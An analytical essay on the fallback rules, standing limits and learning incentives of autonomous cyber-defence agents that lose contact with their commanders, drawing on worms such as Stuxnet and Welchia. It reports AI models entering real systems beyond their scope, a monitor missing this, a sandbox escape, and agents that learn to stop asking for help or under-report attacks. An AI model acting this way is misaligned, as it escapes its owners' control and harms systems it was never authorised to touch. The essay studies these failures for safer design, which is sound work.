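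The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user for a decision. It then waited indefinitely for a reply, which left colleagues sitting in the meeting room when an absent user did not answer. The researchers added a time-out so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without a reply. One Friday agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

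The time-out failed because it did not account for how harmful Friday's own decision might be. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with strategies that plan every transfer of control in advance. One strategy, H(5)A, gives the human five minutes to decide and then returns the decision to the agent. A strategy can also include an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. To compare strategies, the researchers take the expected quality of a decision made at time *t*, subtract the harm caused by waiting until then, and average the result over the possible reply times.

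| Situation | Friday decides at once | Friday asks and waits indefinitely | Friday asks, then takes the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The scores have no natural unit, and some are large and negative because the model's penalty for waiting grows exponentially. The useful columns to compare are the first and last. Asking first scores much better when the user is likely to answer soon, but no better when a roomful of people is waiting for somebody who probably won't reply.

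Scerri and colleagues also prove that an agent should sometimes never take back a decision it has handed to a person. A time-out makes sense only if something changes during the wait. If the chance of a reply in the next minute stays constant and each further minute of waiting does no more harm than the last, the agent's original reasons for asking are just as good an hour later.

The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the planned strategies did not repeat the earlier serious mistakes. Users could add their own rules, for instance to stop Friday from deciding alone just before a meeting. These results are good evidence that planning works better than a fixed time-out, but only ten people, including the researchers, used the system heavily, and nobody was trying to trick it.

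### How long to wait

A cyber-defence agent's wait does change something, because each minute of silence makes it more likely that the link is dead. Suppose an agent suspects a program and can quarantine it:

- The program is hostile with probability *p* = 0.7.
- If hostile, it does damage of *d* = 1 per minute until somebody stops it.
- Quarantining it wrongly costs *C* = 10.
- The link is dead with probability *q* = 0.2.
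- If the link works, a person replies at a rate of λ = 0.5 per minute, or after two minutes on average, and always answers correctly.

At the start, the agent can expect replies at a rate of 0.4 per minute, because the link has an 80% chance of working. After *t* minutes without an answer, the rate has fallen to

*h*(*t*) = λ(1 − *q*)e^(−λ*t*) / ((1 − *q*)e^(−λ*t*) + *q*)

A reply is valuable because it may prevent a wrongful quarantine, which would cost (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Waiting costs *pd* per minute. The agent should therefore wait while

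*h*(*t*)(1 − *p*)*C* > *pd*

At first, the benefit of waiting another minute is about 1.2 and the harm is 0.7. After about 3 minutes, the chance that the link is dead has risen from 20% to 53%, and the benefit of waiting has fallen to 0.7. It no longer exceeds the harm, so the agent should act.

| Time the agent waits before acting alone | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| 1 minute | 2.64 |
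| 3 minutes | 2.43 |
| 5 minutes | 2.53 |
| 10 minutes | 3.13 |

The owner does not need to set the timer very precisely, since waiting five minutes is almost as good as waiting three. But the best wait depends heavily on the action and the link. If the loss from a wrongful quarantine is 50 instead of 10, the agent should wait 7.3 minutes. If the loss is 10 but the link is dead with probability 0.6, the agent should act at once. A single time-out for all actions, like Friday's five minutes, will therefore be wrong for many of them.

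The agent could also find out whether the link works. If the command node automatically acknowledges each request within a second or so, an agent that gets an acknowledgement knows a person will probably reply. With these numbers, it should wait as long as necessary, which is the case Scerri and colleagues identified. If no acknowledgement comes, it should act immediately. This policy reduces the expected loss from 2.43 to 1.72. The command node needs to sign its acknowledgements, since an attacker could otherwise fake them to keep the agent waiting. The owner should still set a maximum wait in case the link fails later or an enemy has taken over the command node.

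The model leaves out the possibility that ransomware does more damage in its third minute than in its first, and the fact that analysts make mistakes. Both are reasons to act sooner. The most doubtful number is *p*, because it is the agent's own estimate, and a small error in it can change the decision. At 80% confidence, the agent in this example would not wait at all.

### When an enemy causes the silence

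The model assumes that the link fails by chance, but an enemy who can jam the link can choose when it fails. If the agent acts after three minutes of silence, the enemy can make it act by jamming the link for three minutes. The enemy may want this if the suspected program is one the crew needs.

An attacker can also choose the agent's target by planting false signs. De Lucia and colleagues describe an agent on a robotic vehicle that blocks traffic when a program tries to contact a website associated with malware. An attacker who can make the navigation software contact that site may get the agent to cut that software off. If the agent would normally ask a person first, the attacker can jam the link so that nobody can refuse. The agent will then have attacked its own host, and its log will show that it followed the fallback rule.

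An attacker may be able to trigger a low-impact action with false signs alone, since the agent in the example takes such actions at 80% confidence without waiting for an answer. Jamming matters more for high-impact actions, where the agent would otherwise give a person time to answer. The owner therefore needs to check most carefully the fallback rule for actions that normally require approval.

An enemy might also jam the link on quiet days. If the agent estimates *q* from experience, these outages will raise its estimate, and once *q* passes about 53% the agent will stop waiting altogether. De Lucia and colleagues likewise warn against an agent learning that requests are "generally fruitless". The owner should set the value of *q* used for this decision and change it only after a review.

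Jamming is also some evidence of a real attack, but it doesn't show which program is hostile. If the agent becomes more suspicious of everything when the link fails, the jammer gains two advantages, because the agent lowers its standard of evidence while it is cut off from its adviser.

If the agent refuses to act when no order comes, an enemy could switch off the defence by jamming the link. In the 2023 book *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, the chapter on risk by Ligo, Kott and colleagues lists tampering among the dangers that such agents introduce, and warns that these dangers may be greater than the ones the agents are meant to reduce. Any fallback rule will give a jammer some advantage, so the owner has to choose one that keeps this advantage as small as possible.

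### Four fallback rules

The owner can tell the agent to do nothing, take a reversible step, ask its peers or act fully. The losses below use the same numbers as before and assume that a dead link comes back after an hour.

| Fallback rule | Expected loss | What a jammer gains | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9.5 | An hour without any defence | Actions that nobody can undo |
| Take a reversible step and keep asking | 1.8 | A temporary disruption | Most actions |
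| Ask peers | Depends on the peers | Little, unless it has captured a peer or deceived several | Uncertain detections |
| Act fully after 3 minutes | 2.4 | A way to trigger the action | Fast attacks where a mistake costs little |

#### Do nothing

Oktenli argues that before a consequential action, the system should wait for a limited time and then abort if authorisation has not arrived. He is mainly concerned with weapons, where holding fire usually leaves the target as it was, but a cyber-defence agent that does nothing leaves malware running. In the example, if the agent knew that the link would be down for an hour, doing nothing would be better than quarantining the program only if a wrongful quarantine caused a loss of more than 140.

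Oktenli's rule suits deletion and overwriting much better, since they are rarely urgent. If Blue-17 had followed the rule, Blue-23 would have survived until somebody could examine it. He also lets a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible.

#### Take a reversible step

The loss of 1.8 in the table is for an agent that pauses the program as soon as it sends its question. The pause is assumed to prevent 90% of the damage and to add 0.2 to the loss per minute if the program is harmless. Pausing leads to a lower loss than waiting three minutes and then quarantining, even though the agent never quarantines the program. Like Friday's 15-minute postponement, it reduces the loss from waiting. If the agent could also quarantine the program after about 7.5 minutes of silence, the loss would fall further, to about 1.1, but a jammer could again trigger a quarantine.

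Some milder steps work less well. Some malware reacts when a defence confines it, and pausing a program that controls a vehicle's brakes could be worse than deleting a document. Reversible steps also add up, as Friday's 50 short postponements did. An agent that renews a ten-minute pause all afternoon has in effect shut the program down for that time. Scerri and colleagues effectively barred Friday from postponing a meeting four or more times, and a cyber-defence agent needs a similar cap on repeated steps.

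#### Ask peers

A peer's opinion can settle an uncertain case. If a peer is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the agent's, its agreement would raise the probability that the program is hostile from 70% to 95%, and the agent should act. If the peer disagreed, the probability would fall to 21%, and the agent should wait up to 8.6 minutes for a person. A peer may also have a working link to the command node and could then pass the question on.

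Getting an honest and independent opinion from peers quickly is difficult. In *Collaboration and Negotiation*, Chatterjee, Bhattacharya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) observe that stealthy agents have to communicate as little as possible and verify what they receive with limited resources. Peers may also have other priorities. Kott and colleagues describe an agent that, on receiving a warning, may comply, finish its own plan first, ask for a favour in return or ignore the warning. If an enemy has planted the same false sign on every device, the peers will all agree on the wrong answer.

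De Lucia and colleagues suggest that several nodes should have to approve before an agent copies itself to a new device. This would at least have slowed Blue-17 down and given Blue-19 a chance to object.

Blue-17 also never asks the soldier who may be carrying the phone. In the AICA book, Holder, Chen and colleagues expect an agent's main users to be frontline operators with little or no expertise in cyber security or AI. They can't judge a malware alert, but they may be able to answer "Are you using this radio?", which would help the agent judge how much harm a mistake would do. The agent needs to ask without the malware being able to see or imitate the question, and it shouldn't interrupt somebody under fire.

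#### Act fully

Full action is the best fallback when an attack does its damage within seconds and the owner can easily repair a mistake. But if both are true, the agent probably should not have needed approval. The choice is harder when the action needs approval because a mistake would be serious, and the attack would be serious too. The owner may then accept full action without an order on a jammed vehicle, but only if milder steps have failed and the agent has evidence that the damage is continuing.

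### Acting on a commander's intent

Armies have long had to plan for subordinates who can't reach their commander. Under *mission command*, the commander explains an operation's purpose, priorities and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose when circumstances change. An agent that receives no orders could do the same, using the commander's intent to choose among the actions its fallback rule allows.

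Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, explain why it is difficult to convey a commander's intent to a machine. Commanders tend to express their intent vaguely and leave many assumptions unspoken. Human subordinates fill the gaps from shared experience, but machines need formal goals and priorities, which Kott and Alberts expect people to find "difficult and infuriating" to provide. They do see an advantage in formal goals, because a machine can flag conflicts between them while there is still time to fix them.

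In terms of the waiting-time model, a statement of intent tells the agent what its mistakes would cost. If the commander says that the crew must be able to call for help, the value of *C* for shutting down the radio goes up, and the agent should wait longer before doing it. A statement for an agent on a military vehicle might read:

> Until the vehicle returns to base, give first priority to keeping the radio working and second priority to the steering, because the crew may need either at any moment. If headquarters does not answer within three minutes, you may confine any other program for up to 30 minutes, but you may not delete anything. These permissions end after 12 hours or when the crew begins a new mission.

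A stated order of priorities is specific enough for an agent to follow, but it loses some of the flexibility that makes intent useful. If malware is using the radio to reveal the vehicle's position, a human subordinate would understand that the crew might be safer with the radio off, but an agent following the priorities would keep it on. The commander could add an exception, but each one makes the statement more like an ordinary list of rules.

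Agents built on language models have less trouble with loosely worded instructions than the machines Kott and Alberts had in mind. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues for using mission command with them. He runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement as a hobby, and writes that they can receive intent, though he learned to express it only after failing. This is one person's experience, and he points out that nobody else audits the results. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* says instead that autonomous systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately. That seems too sweeping for today's agents, which routinely follow informal instructions. But occasional misreadings matter more when no order comes, because nobody can correct them.

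The agent can also understand its instructions and still go wrong because they contain a false statement. Nichols cites three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A commander's statement of intent should therefore distinguish orders from assumptions, and tell the agent to fall back to milder actions if an assumption turns out to be false. The example above assumes that the crew may need the radio at any moment, which stops being true if they abandon the vehicle.

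*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes building the commander's intent and constraints into the system, where they would apply continuously, instead of relying on occasional human intervention. This suits an agent that may lose contact, because it already carries the guidance. However, it can't replace intervention entirely, because the commander's intent may change after the link fails.

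Conditions on the vehicle may change as well. Arne Norlander's chapter in the AICA book, "Command in AICA-Intensive Operations", emphasises that minor decisions can have serious and irreversible consequences for a whole operation. He invokes *requisite variety*, the principle that an organisation's internal workings have to match the turbulence of its surroundings. A single fallback rule for parking, driving and combat would violate that principle. The owner could write a separate rule for each, as long as the agent can reliably tell which applies and an attacker can't easily fake a change from one situation to another.

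Nichols argues that commanders can delegate tasks down a chain of agents but remain accountable for them, since an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind in law. He adds that many agents may share the same underlying model, so if the agent on one vehicle misreads the commander's intent, the agents on all the others could too. Military planners already write down abort criteria and escalation thresholds before an operation, and he thinks commanders should do the same for agents.

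Commanders can also catch misunderstandings beforehand through a *backbrief*, in which subordinates explain how they intend to carry out an order. An agent could do this before it leaves base by describing what it would do if the radio failed in each of 20 situations. If it proposes to shut down the steering of a vehicle crossing a bridge, the commander can correct the order while the link still works.

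## Setting limits that hold when nobody can reach the agent

Once the link has failed, nobody can correct the agent, so its limits must already be in place. A standing limit partly replaces the command channel. For example, an owner who can't order a stray agent to stop can arrange beforehand for it to stop on a certain date. Unlike fallback rules, which rely on the agent's judgement, a standing limit should hold even when that judgement is wrong.

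### Limits in the agent and limits in the machine

An owner can put a limit in the agent's own code or in the device that runs it. Suppose an agent may run only until 1 March. The agent could check the date and shut itself down, or the device could refuse to run it after that date. Both work equally well until a bug, malware or faulty learning changes the agent, which may remove the agent's own check but not the device's.

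In the NATO workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner similarly distinguish between restricting an agent and relying on it to guide itself by a code of behaviour, and they put restriction first. Their examples of restrictions include mechanical governors on a device's range and limits on its computing resources or network access. They judge an agent's risk by its reach and impact, and argue that its reach must not exceed what the mission needs.

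They are less sure about self-guidance, because an agent may be unable to detect that its rules have been corrupted. They raise the possibility of storing the rules separately and having the agent destroy itself, and perhaps its device, if anything changes them. This would stop a corrupted agent, but an attacker could destroy a sound agent by altering a single rule.

### Six limits and how they fail

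| Limit | Enforced by the agent | Enforced by the machine | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on where it may run | It checks that it is on an approved device | Only approved devices have the software it needs to run | The agent mistakes its location, or an enemy captures an approved device |
| Consent before it copies itself | It counts its peers' approvals | The receiving device counts them | Peers are out of reach or make the same mistake |
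| Removal when out of bounds | It deletes itself | The device deletes any agent without a valid permit | An enemy fakes the signs, or nobody has prepared the device |
| Expiry date | It checks the date and shuts down | The device stops running it | The clock is wrong, or the owner still needs the defence |
| Physical separation | Not possible | No connection exists between the agent and the dangerous function | Somebody adds a connection |
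| Fail-safe state | It stops making changes when it detects a fault | A separate timer disables or restarts it | The state is unsafe in that situation, or every agent enters it at once |

The Blue-17 scenario strongly limits where an agent can run. De Lucia and colleagues assume that each approved device already has a container, a closed environment in which the agent operates. A copy that reached a civilian's phone could not start, because the phone would have no container. Having the agent check its network address would be a much weaker limit, because private networks reuse the same addresses. A headquarters and a nearby café may both have a machine at 192.168.1.4. The difference matters because De Lucia and colleagues expect military devices to operate in cities, surrounded by civilian devices.

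They also propose boundary rules that would make an agent remove itself if it left its intended network, though they say the effects of such controls need more research. The agent could remove itself by mistake, for example if mechanics replace a vehicle's radio and the network then looks unfamiliar enough to trigger the rule. Self-removal can also destroy the records that would explain how the agent left its network. It would be safer for the agent to stop acting first, and delete itself only if it still finds no approved device after a set time.

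Requiring consent from other nodes, which De Lucia and colleagues also suggest, fails more safely. Suppose an agent needs approval from three of five peers to copy itself. If it can reach each peer 90% of the time, and the links fail independently, it can get three approvals 99% of the time. If jamming cuts the chance of reaching each peer to 30%, the agent can get three approvals only 16% of the time. Without them it stays where it is, which may leave a device undefended but doesn't spread a mistake. The receiving device has to verify the approvals itself, since a faulty agent might miscount them.

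Physical separation doesn't depend on software. Thomas and Drašar suggest that engineers could build an armed system in two tiers and confine the agent to the one that can't kill anyone. A rogue agent would then have no path to the weapons, but it could still mislead the person who controls them, for example by altering what a sensor displays. The agent also couldn't defend the tier that holds the weapons.

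A fail-safe state is what the agent or its device falls back to after a fault. Kott and colleagues list when and how to enter this state among AICA's open research questions. Stopping the agent is not always enough, because a hospital server it has isolated stays isolated unless the block expires automatically. A separate timer, called a watchdog, can detect a frozen agent because the agent has to reset it every few seconds. But it won't detect an agent that is still running and pursuing the wrong goal, since that agent will also reset the timer.

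Blowers, Harney and Wehner describe another danger with the example of network gateways that each learn to slow down when one source suddenly sends more traffic. This is sensible for one gateway, but in an emergency all of them would slow down just when people most needed the network. Fail-safe rules can pose the same danger if every agent on a vehicle responds to the same disturbance by standing down.

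### Four worms and their limits

A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself to other machines, whereas a virus attaches to another program. Worms are useful test cases because their authors usually can't recall them.

| Worm | Standing limit | Command channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Surplus copies on a machine quit, with exceptions | None that worked | Copies accumulated and overloaded machines |
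| Welchia (2003) | Removed itself when it started up in 2004 | None known | The date removed many copies, after months of disruption |
| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Stopped on 24 June 2012; narrow target; cap on spread by USB drive | Two websites, and updates between infected machines | It spread far beyond its target, but the narrow target limited physical damage |
| Linux.Wifatch (2014) | Disappeared when the device restarted | Signed commands over a peer-to-peer network | The authors could command it, but devices could catch it again |

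#### The Morris worm

Starting on the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted the Internet for days. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, studied three reconstructions of its code and found nothing in them designed to destroy data. The worm did its damage by infecting the same machines repeatedly, until some were running so many copies that they could do no other work.

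Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote the worm, had included a limit on how many copies ran on one machine. Each copy could look for others there, and if two found each other, one chosen at random would quit. But the copy due to quit spent a long time guessing passwords before it did. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, so a machine infected 70 times would end up with about ten permanent copies.

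Spafford thinks the exception in Morris's worm was probably there to stop administrators from running a fake worm that signalled real ones to quit. The designer of a defence agent has the same problem, since an enemy may exploit any limit that makes the agent stop. Morris dealt with it by weakening the worm's limit, which helped to overload the machines.

He had no way to call the worm back either. The code tried to send a message to a computer at Berkeley about once every 15 infections, but a programming error prevented this, and Spafford suspects that the message may have been only a decoy. Researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within 12 hours, but these spread more slowly because some sites had disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves.

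#### Welchia

Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm. It broke into Windows machines, removed Blaster and tried to install the Microsoft patch for the flaw that Blaster used. Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, found that Welchia removed only the original Blaster, although two variants were already circulating, and installed the patch only on certain language versions of Windows. It also broke in through a second flaw, which it left unpatched, and opened two new holes on each machine.

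The Welchia worm did its most visible harm by searching for more machines to infect. A Symantec researcher quoted in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* said the traffic was cutting companies off from critical servers and preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

Welchia's removal date worked for many machines, although the test was crude. According to Griffith, the worm checked the date when it started and removed itself only if the year was 2004. A machine left running over New Year stayed infected until somebody restarted it, and one left switched off until 2005 would have kept the worm. The removal also left behind a file-transfer program that the worm had installed.

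In January 2004, Van Dussen (2004), a network operator who had tracked Welchia since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines. Van Dussen told other operators that the worm seemed to have removed itself from the rest when they restarted after 1 January, and that traffic was back to normal. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies than administrators did. It is also the best evidence from the four worms that an expiry date can work without a command channel.

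Griffith mentions that administrators could remove Welchia early by setting a machine's clock to 2004. An attacker could use the same trick against a defence agent, so an expiry date needs a clock that malware can't change. For instance, the device could use a separate hardware counter that only runs forwards.

A second version of Welchia, written to remove a worm called Mydoom.A, appeared on 12 February 2004. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) notes that Mydoom.A was programmed to stop spreading that day.

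#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of Symantec, analyses how it worked. Stuxnet was set to stop infecting machines after 24 June 2012. An infected USB drive could pass it to only three computers, and it attacked only industrial equipment that matched a particular configuration.

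The cap on USB drives did not contain Stuxnet, which had infected about 100,000 machines by late September 2010. One reason is that it could also spread over local networks, where the cap did not apply. The narrow target did much more to prevent physical damage elsewhere. Blowers, Harney and Wehner cite Stuxnet's spread to the wider world as a warning against assuming that an agent on an isolated network has little reach.

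Stuxnet's operators could update it through two websites until it was discovered and security researchers redirected the traffic. Its expiry date did not depend on the websites, so it remained in force. It is hard to say how much the date achieved, because antivirus products had already been removing Stuxnet for two years when it arrived.

#### Linux.Wifatch

Wifatch spread uninvited to home routers and other small devices with weak passwords, removed malware from them and closed Telnet, an insecure remote-login service. It left a message advising owners to change their passwords and update their devices. A researcher noticed it on his own router in 2014. Mario Ballano of Symantec described it the following year in *Is There an Internet-of-Things Vigilante Out There?* and estimated that it was on tens of thousands of devices.

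Wifatch had the best command channel of the four. Infected devices exchanged updates over a peer-to-peer network and accepted commands only if they carried its creators' cryptographic signature. Ballano saw no malicious use of the channel. Any owner could remove Wifatch by restarting the device, but Wifatch could reinfect the device if its password was still weak.

Wifatch's creators could control the worm, but the owners of the infected devices had little say. The worm kept its own command channel open but shut off Telnet, so anyone who used Telnet to manage a router lost that connection.

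### The dispute over good viruses

The idea of a useful virus is almost as old as the term "computer virus". Fred Cohen, who introduced the term in computer science, suggested in 1984 that a virus could compress programs to save disk space, with the user's permission. Vesselin Bontchev collected the objections ten years later in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*

Some of Bontchev's objections concern permission. A virus changes other people's systems without their consent, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. Others concern engineering. The virus's author can't control where it goes, can't easily correct a bug in copies that have already spread, and can't test it on every system it will meet. Self-copying also uses resources. Bontchev also argued that an ordinary program can usually do the same job without spreading.

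Kott and colleagues reply that AICA is not a virus, because it copies itself only under explicit conditions and between authorised, cooperative nodes. The requirement for AICA is stricter, allowing self-copying only under "exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity".

A military force that owns every device can consent to copying between them, which is a good answer to the objections about permission. Welchia's and Wifatch's victims gave no such consent. Ownership does much less to answer the engineering objections, because Welchia would still have overloaded the servers of a company that had invited it onto its network.

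An earlier experiment shows that an authorised program can also get out of control. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built worms between 1979 and 1981 to share useful work among its own computers. Spafford notes that some "got away" during tests. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, who ran the experiments, described in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) how a damaged copy crashed machines around the building overnight. They stopped it by sending every worm a command to quit. This worked because their network was running and nobody was attacking it, and AICA's owner can't count on either condition.

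The reply also depends on somebody specifying the conditions, which Kott and colleagues do not do. De Lucia and colleagues want agents to move freely between authorised devices, and Blue-17 copies itself in response to a single invalid signature. Jamming or a forged message could produce an invalid signature several times a day, so that condition is hard to call exceptional.

The agent often doesn't need to copy itself. An owner could put a dormant agent in read-only storage on every device before deployment. If Blue-23 failed, its device could restore the approved version from storage without receiving a copy of Blue-17. Self-copying would then be necessary only for devices that nobody had prepared, where an agent usually shouldn't be running.

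### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

Four incidents at Anthropic, including the three that Nichols cites, show what can happen when an agent's boundaries exist mainly in its instructions. In each, a Claude model entered real computer systems during a cyber-security exercise. Anthropic disclosed the first three in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and covered all four in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

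In the exercises, the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to Anthropic, the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, and none of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Anthropic at first thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, because their written reasoning often described the internet as simulated. It revised this explanation in September after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

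The models differed in what would stop them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third, internal model stopped when it realised that its environment was real, but continued in most reruns.

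The prompts said that the models had no internet access but did not forbid them to use it, so the incidents don't show models breaking a direct order. A clear prohibition might have prevented some of the incidents. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", to state what is in scope, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

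Closing the connection would have been more reliable than any wording of the instructions. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better training has helped but cannot yet replace isolation. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

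A monitor outside the agent can also fail if it relies on the agent's account. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on its reasoning that nothing was real. The company's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. For a standing limit, the device should therefore check where a message is going, whatever reason the agent gives for sending it.

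These were attack exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AICA's task is defence, but it is also meant to pursue an opponent persistently, and it may have less supervision than the models did.

Enforced boundaries can fail too. Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment, and a single mistake in it was enough to make the boundary fail. In a separate case at OpenAI, models escaped from a properly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. An owner therefore needs several barriers that don't share a weakness, such as a container that runs only on approved devices and a separate network filter that blocks traffic to all other devices.

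### When a limit is wrong

The main objection to standing limits is that the people who write them can't foresee every situation. AICA, for example, is allowed to take destructive actions only on its own computer. Suppose malware has disabled the agent on the computer that controls a vehicle's brakes, and the agent on the neighbouring computer could delete the malware. If the neighbouring agent obeys the limit, the vehicle may crash. Blowers, Harney and Wehner accept that restricting an agent may prevent it from meeting the mission's needs.

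The limit should hold even when the agent is sure that breaking it is right, because the limit exists for cases where the agent is sure but mistaken. The 2026 incidents suggest that a model under pressure to finish a task can find reasons to believe that a boundary doesn't matter. An attacker can give it more such reasons by planting false evidence.

A better remedy is to let somebody else lift the limit. The crew, who know whether the brakes are working, could have a physical switch that gives the agent access to the brake computer for ten minutes. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody to turn the switch, so its owner has to write the exception beforehand or accept that the limit will sometimes lead to the loss of a vehicle.

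Designers can find some of the missing exceptions in simulation. Blowers, Harney and Wehner report that some researchers want to leave learning agents unconstrained until they have seen in simulation what the agents can discover, because an agent may find solutions no person would have considered. This is a good reason to give an agent more freedom in a simulation, as long as the simulation is isolated. The owner can then widen a limit before deployment if the results justify it.

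An expiry date raises a similar problem, because it can end a defence that the owner still needs. Blaster persisted for years after Welchia's removal date. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reported that Microsoft's removal tool was still finding 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day in December 2005. Few administrators would have wanted Welchia back, but the owner of a sound agent could lose it at a bad moment.

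The choice of date is a trade-off between losing the defence early and letting a stray agent run for longer. Suppose missions last ten days on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so that any mission still under way has another ten days to go on average:

| Agent expires after | Chance that the mission outlasts it | Longest a stray agent can run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 37% | 10 days |
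| 20 days | 14% | 20 days |
| 30 days | 5% | 30 days |
| 46 days | 1% | 46 days |

Let *m* be the average length of a mission, *U* the harm from a day without the defence, *s* the share of agents that go astray at the outset, and *H* the harm that a stray agent does in a day. The total expected harm is lowest when the agent expires after

*m* × ln(*U* / (*s* × *H*))

If 1% of agents go astray and a day with a stray agent does as much harm as a day without defence, the best expiry is about 46 days. If the stray agent does ten times as much harm, the best expiry falls to 23 days. An owner who has good limits on where the agent can run can set a later expiry date, because *s* will be smaller.

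The agent's permissions can also expire at different times. Permission to copy itself could end after a day, permission to delete files after the planned length of the mission, and permission to quarantine them a few weeks later. After that, the agent could still watch and keep records. A crew member or mechanic could renew the other permissions in person with a hardware key, which doesn't need a radio link. The device should check the key and enforce the expiry dates so the agent can't extend its own permissions.

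## Keeping a learning agent willing to ask and obey

An agent can respect all its standing limits and still learn that asking its owner for advice is "generally fruitless", as Kott and colleagues warn. Ordinary reinforcement learning will produce this result without any malfunction if communication links are poor and waiting lowers the reward.

### How an agent learns to stop asking

A reinforcement-learning agent estimates how much reward each action brings and updates the estimate after each attempt. De Lucia and colleagues suggest giving Blue-17 a positive reward for the course of action that defeated Red-35. But Blue-17 had asked the command node and its peers for help, received no reply in time and succeeded alone. The reward would therefore favour acting alone over spending time on requests for help.

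Suppose an agent can either act at once or ask first:

- Acting at once earns 5 on average.
- Asking earns 8 if an answer comes, because a person prevents some mistakes.
- Asking earns 3 if no answer comes, because the agent loses 2 by waiting and then acts alone.

The agent learns to ask at base, where 90% of requests get an answer and asking earns 7.5 on average, but learns not to ask on a jammed vehicle, where only 20% get an answer and asking earns 4. This change can be quick. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, eight unanswered requests in a row lower the estimated value of asking from 7.5 to below 5.

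Asking less is reasonable while the link is down, but the agent can keep doing so after the jamming ends. Once it stops asking, it no longer finds out whether anyone would answer, so its estimate of the chance of an answer stays low even after the vehicle returns to base. Many learning agents occasionally pick an action at random to explore. If this agent did so in 1% of its decisions, it would ask about once in 200 decisions. On a live system, the owner may sensibly have switched random actions off, and then the agent would never ask again. An enemy could cause this deliberately by jamming eight requests.

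Other features of the design can make the problem worse. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, so waiting for an answer makes asking less attractive even without an explicit penalty. The reward may also leave out harm that the agent can't observe. If the agent shuts down a radio the crew needed but still earns the full reward for removing the malware, acting alone looks better than it was.

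Kott and colleagues also sketch an agent that stores past episodes and reuses one that began in a similar situation and ended well. This agent could develop the same habit, because episodes without requests would tend to end better on a vehicle whose communications are jammed.

### AGENTX's reward for calling for help

The 2017 NATO workshop produced a small sample agent called AGENTX, which Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell describe in the report by Kott and colleagues. AGENTX manages decoy servers on a cloud platform. Its job is deception, so it has to call other agents or people when an attack needs a stronger response. It learns from this reward:

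*R* = *a* × (attacks on decoys / attacks on real servers) + *b* × (resources freed or used / resources available) + *c* × (justified calls for help / false alarms)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each term. The last term is meant to discourage unnecessary calls, but it also discourages useful ones.

Suppose AGENTX suspects twelve attacks, of which nine are real. If it calls for help every time, it makes nine justified calls and three false ones, and the term is 3. If it drops the five most doubtful calls, it makes six justified calls and one false one, and the term doubles to 6 even though the agent has failed to report three real attacks.

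The dropped calls are also the ones where an answer is worth most. Suppose responding to a real attack gains 10 and responding to a false one loses 10. Three of the five dropped calls involved real attacks, so without advice the best policy is to respond to all five, for an average gain of 2. A person who could tell the real attacks from the false ones would raise the average to 6, so each answer is worth 4. In the seven cases that AGENTX still reports, an answer is worth only about 1.4, because the agent was nearly always right.

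The term also makes a successful agent more reluctant to call. After *J* justified calls and *F* false alarms, another call raises the expected ratio only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds

*J* / (*J* + *F* + 1)

AGENTX needs 75% confidence to call again after six justified calls and one false alarm, and 91% after 60 justified calls and five false alarms.

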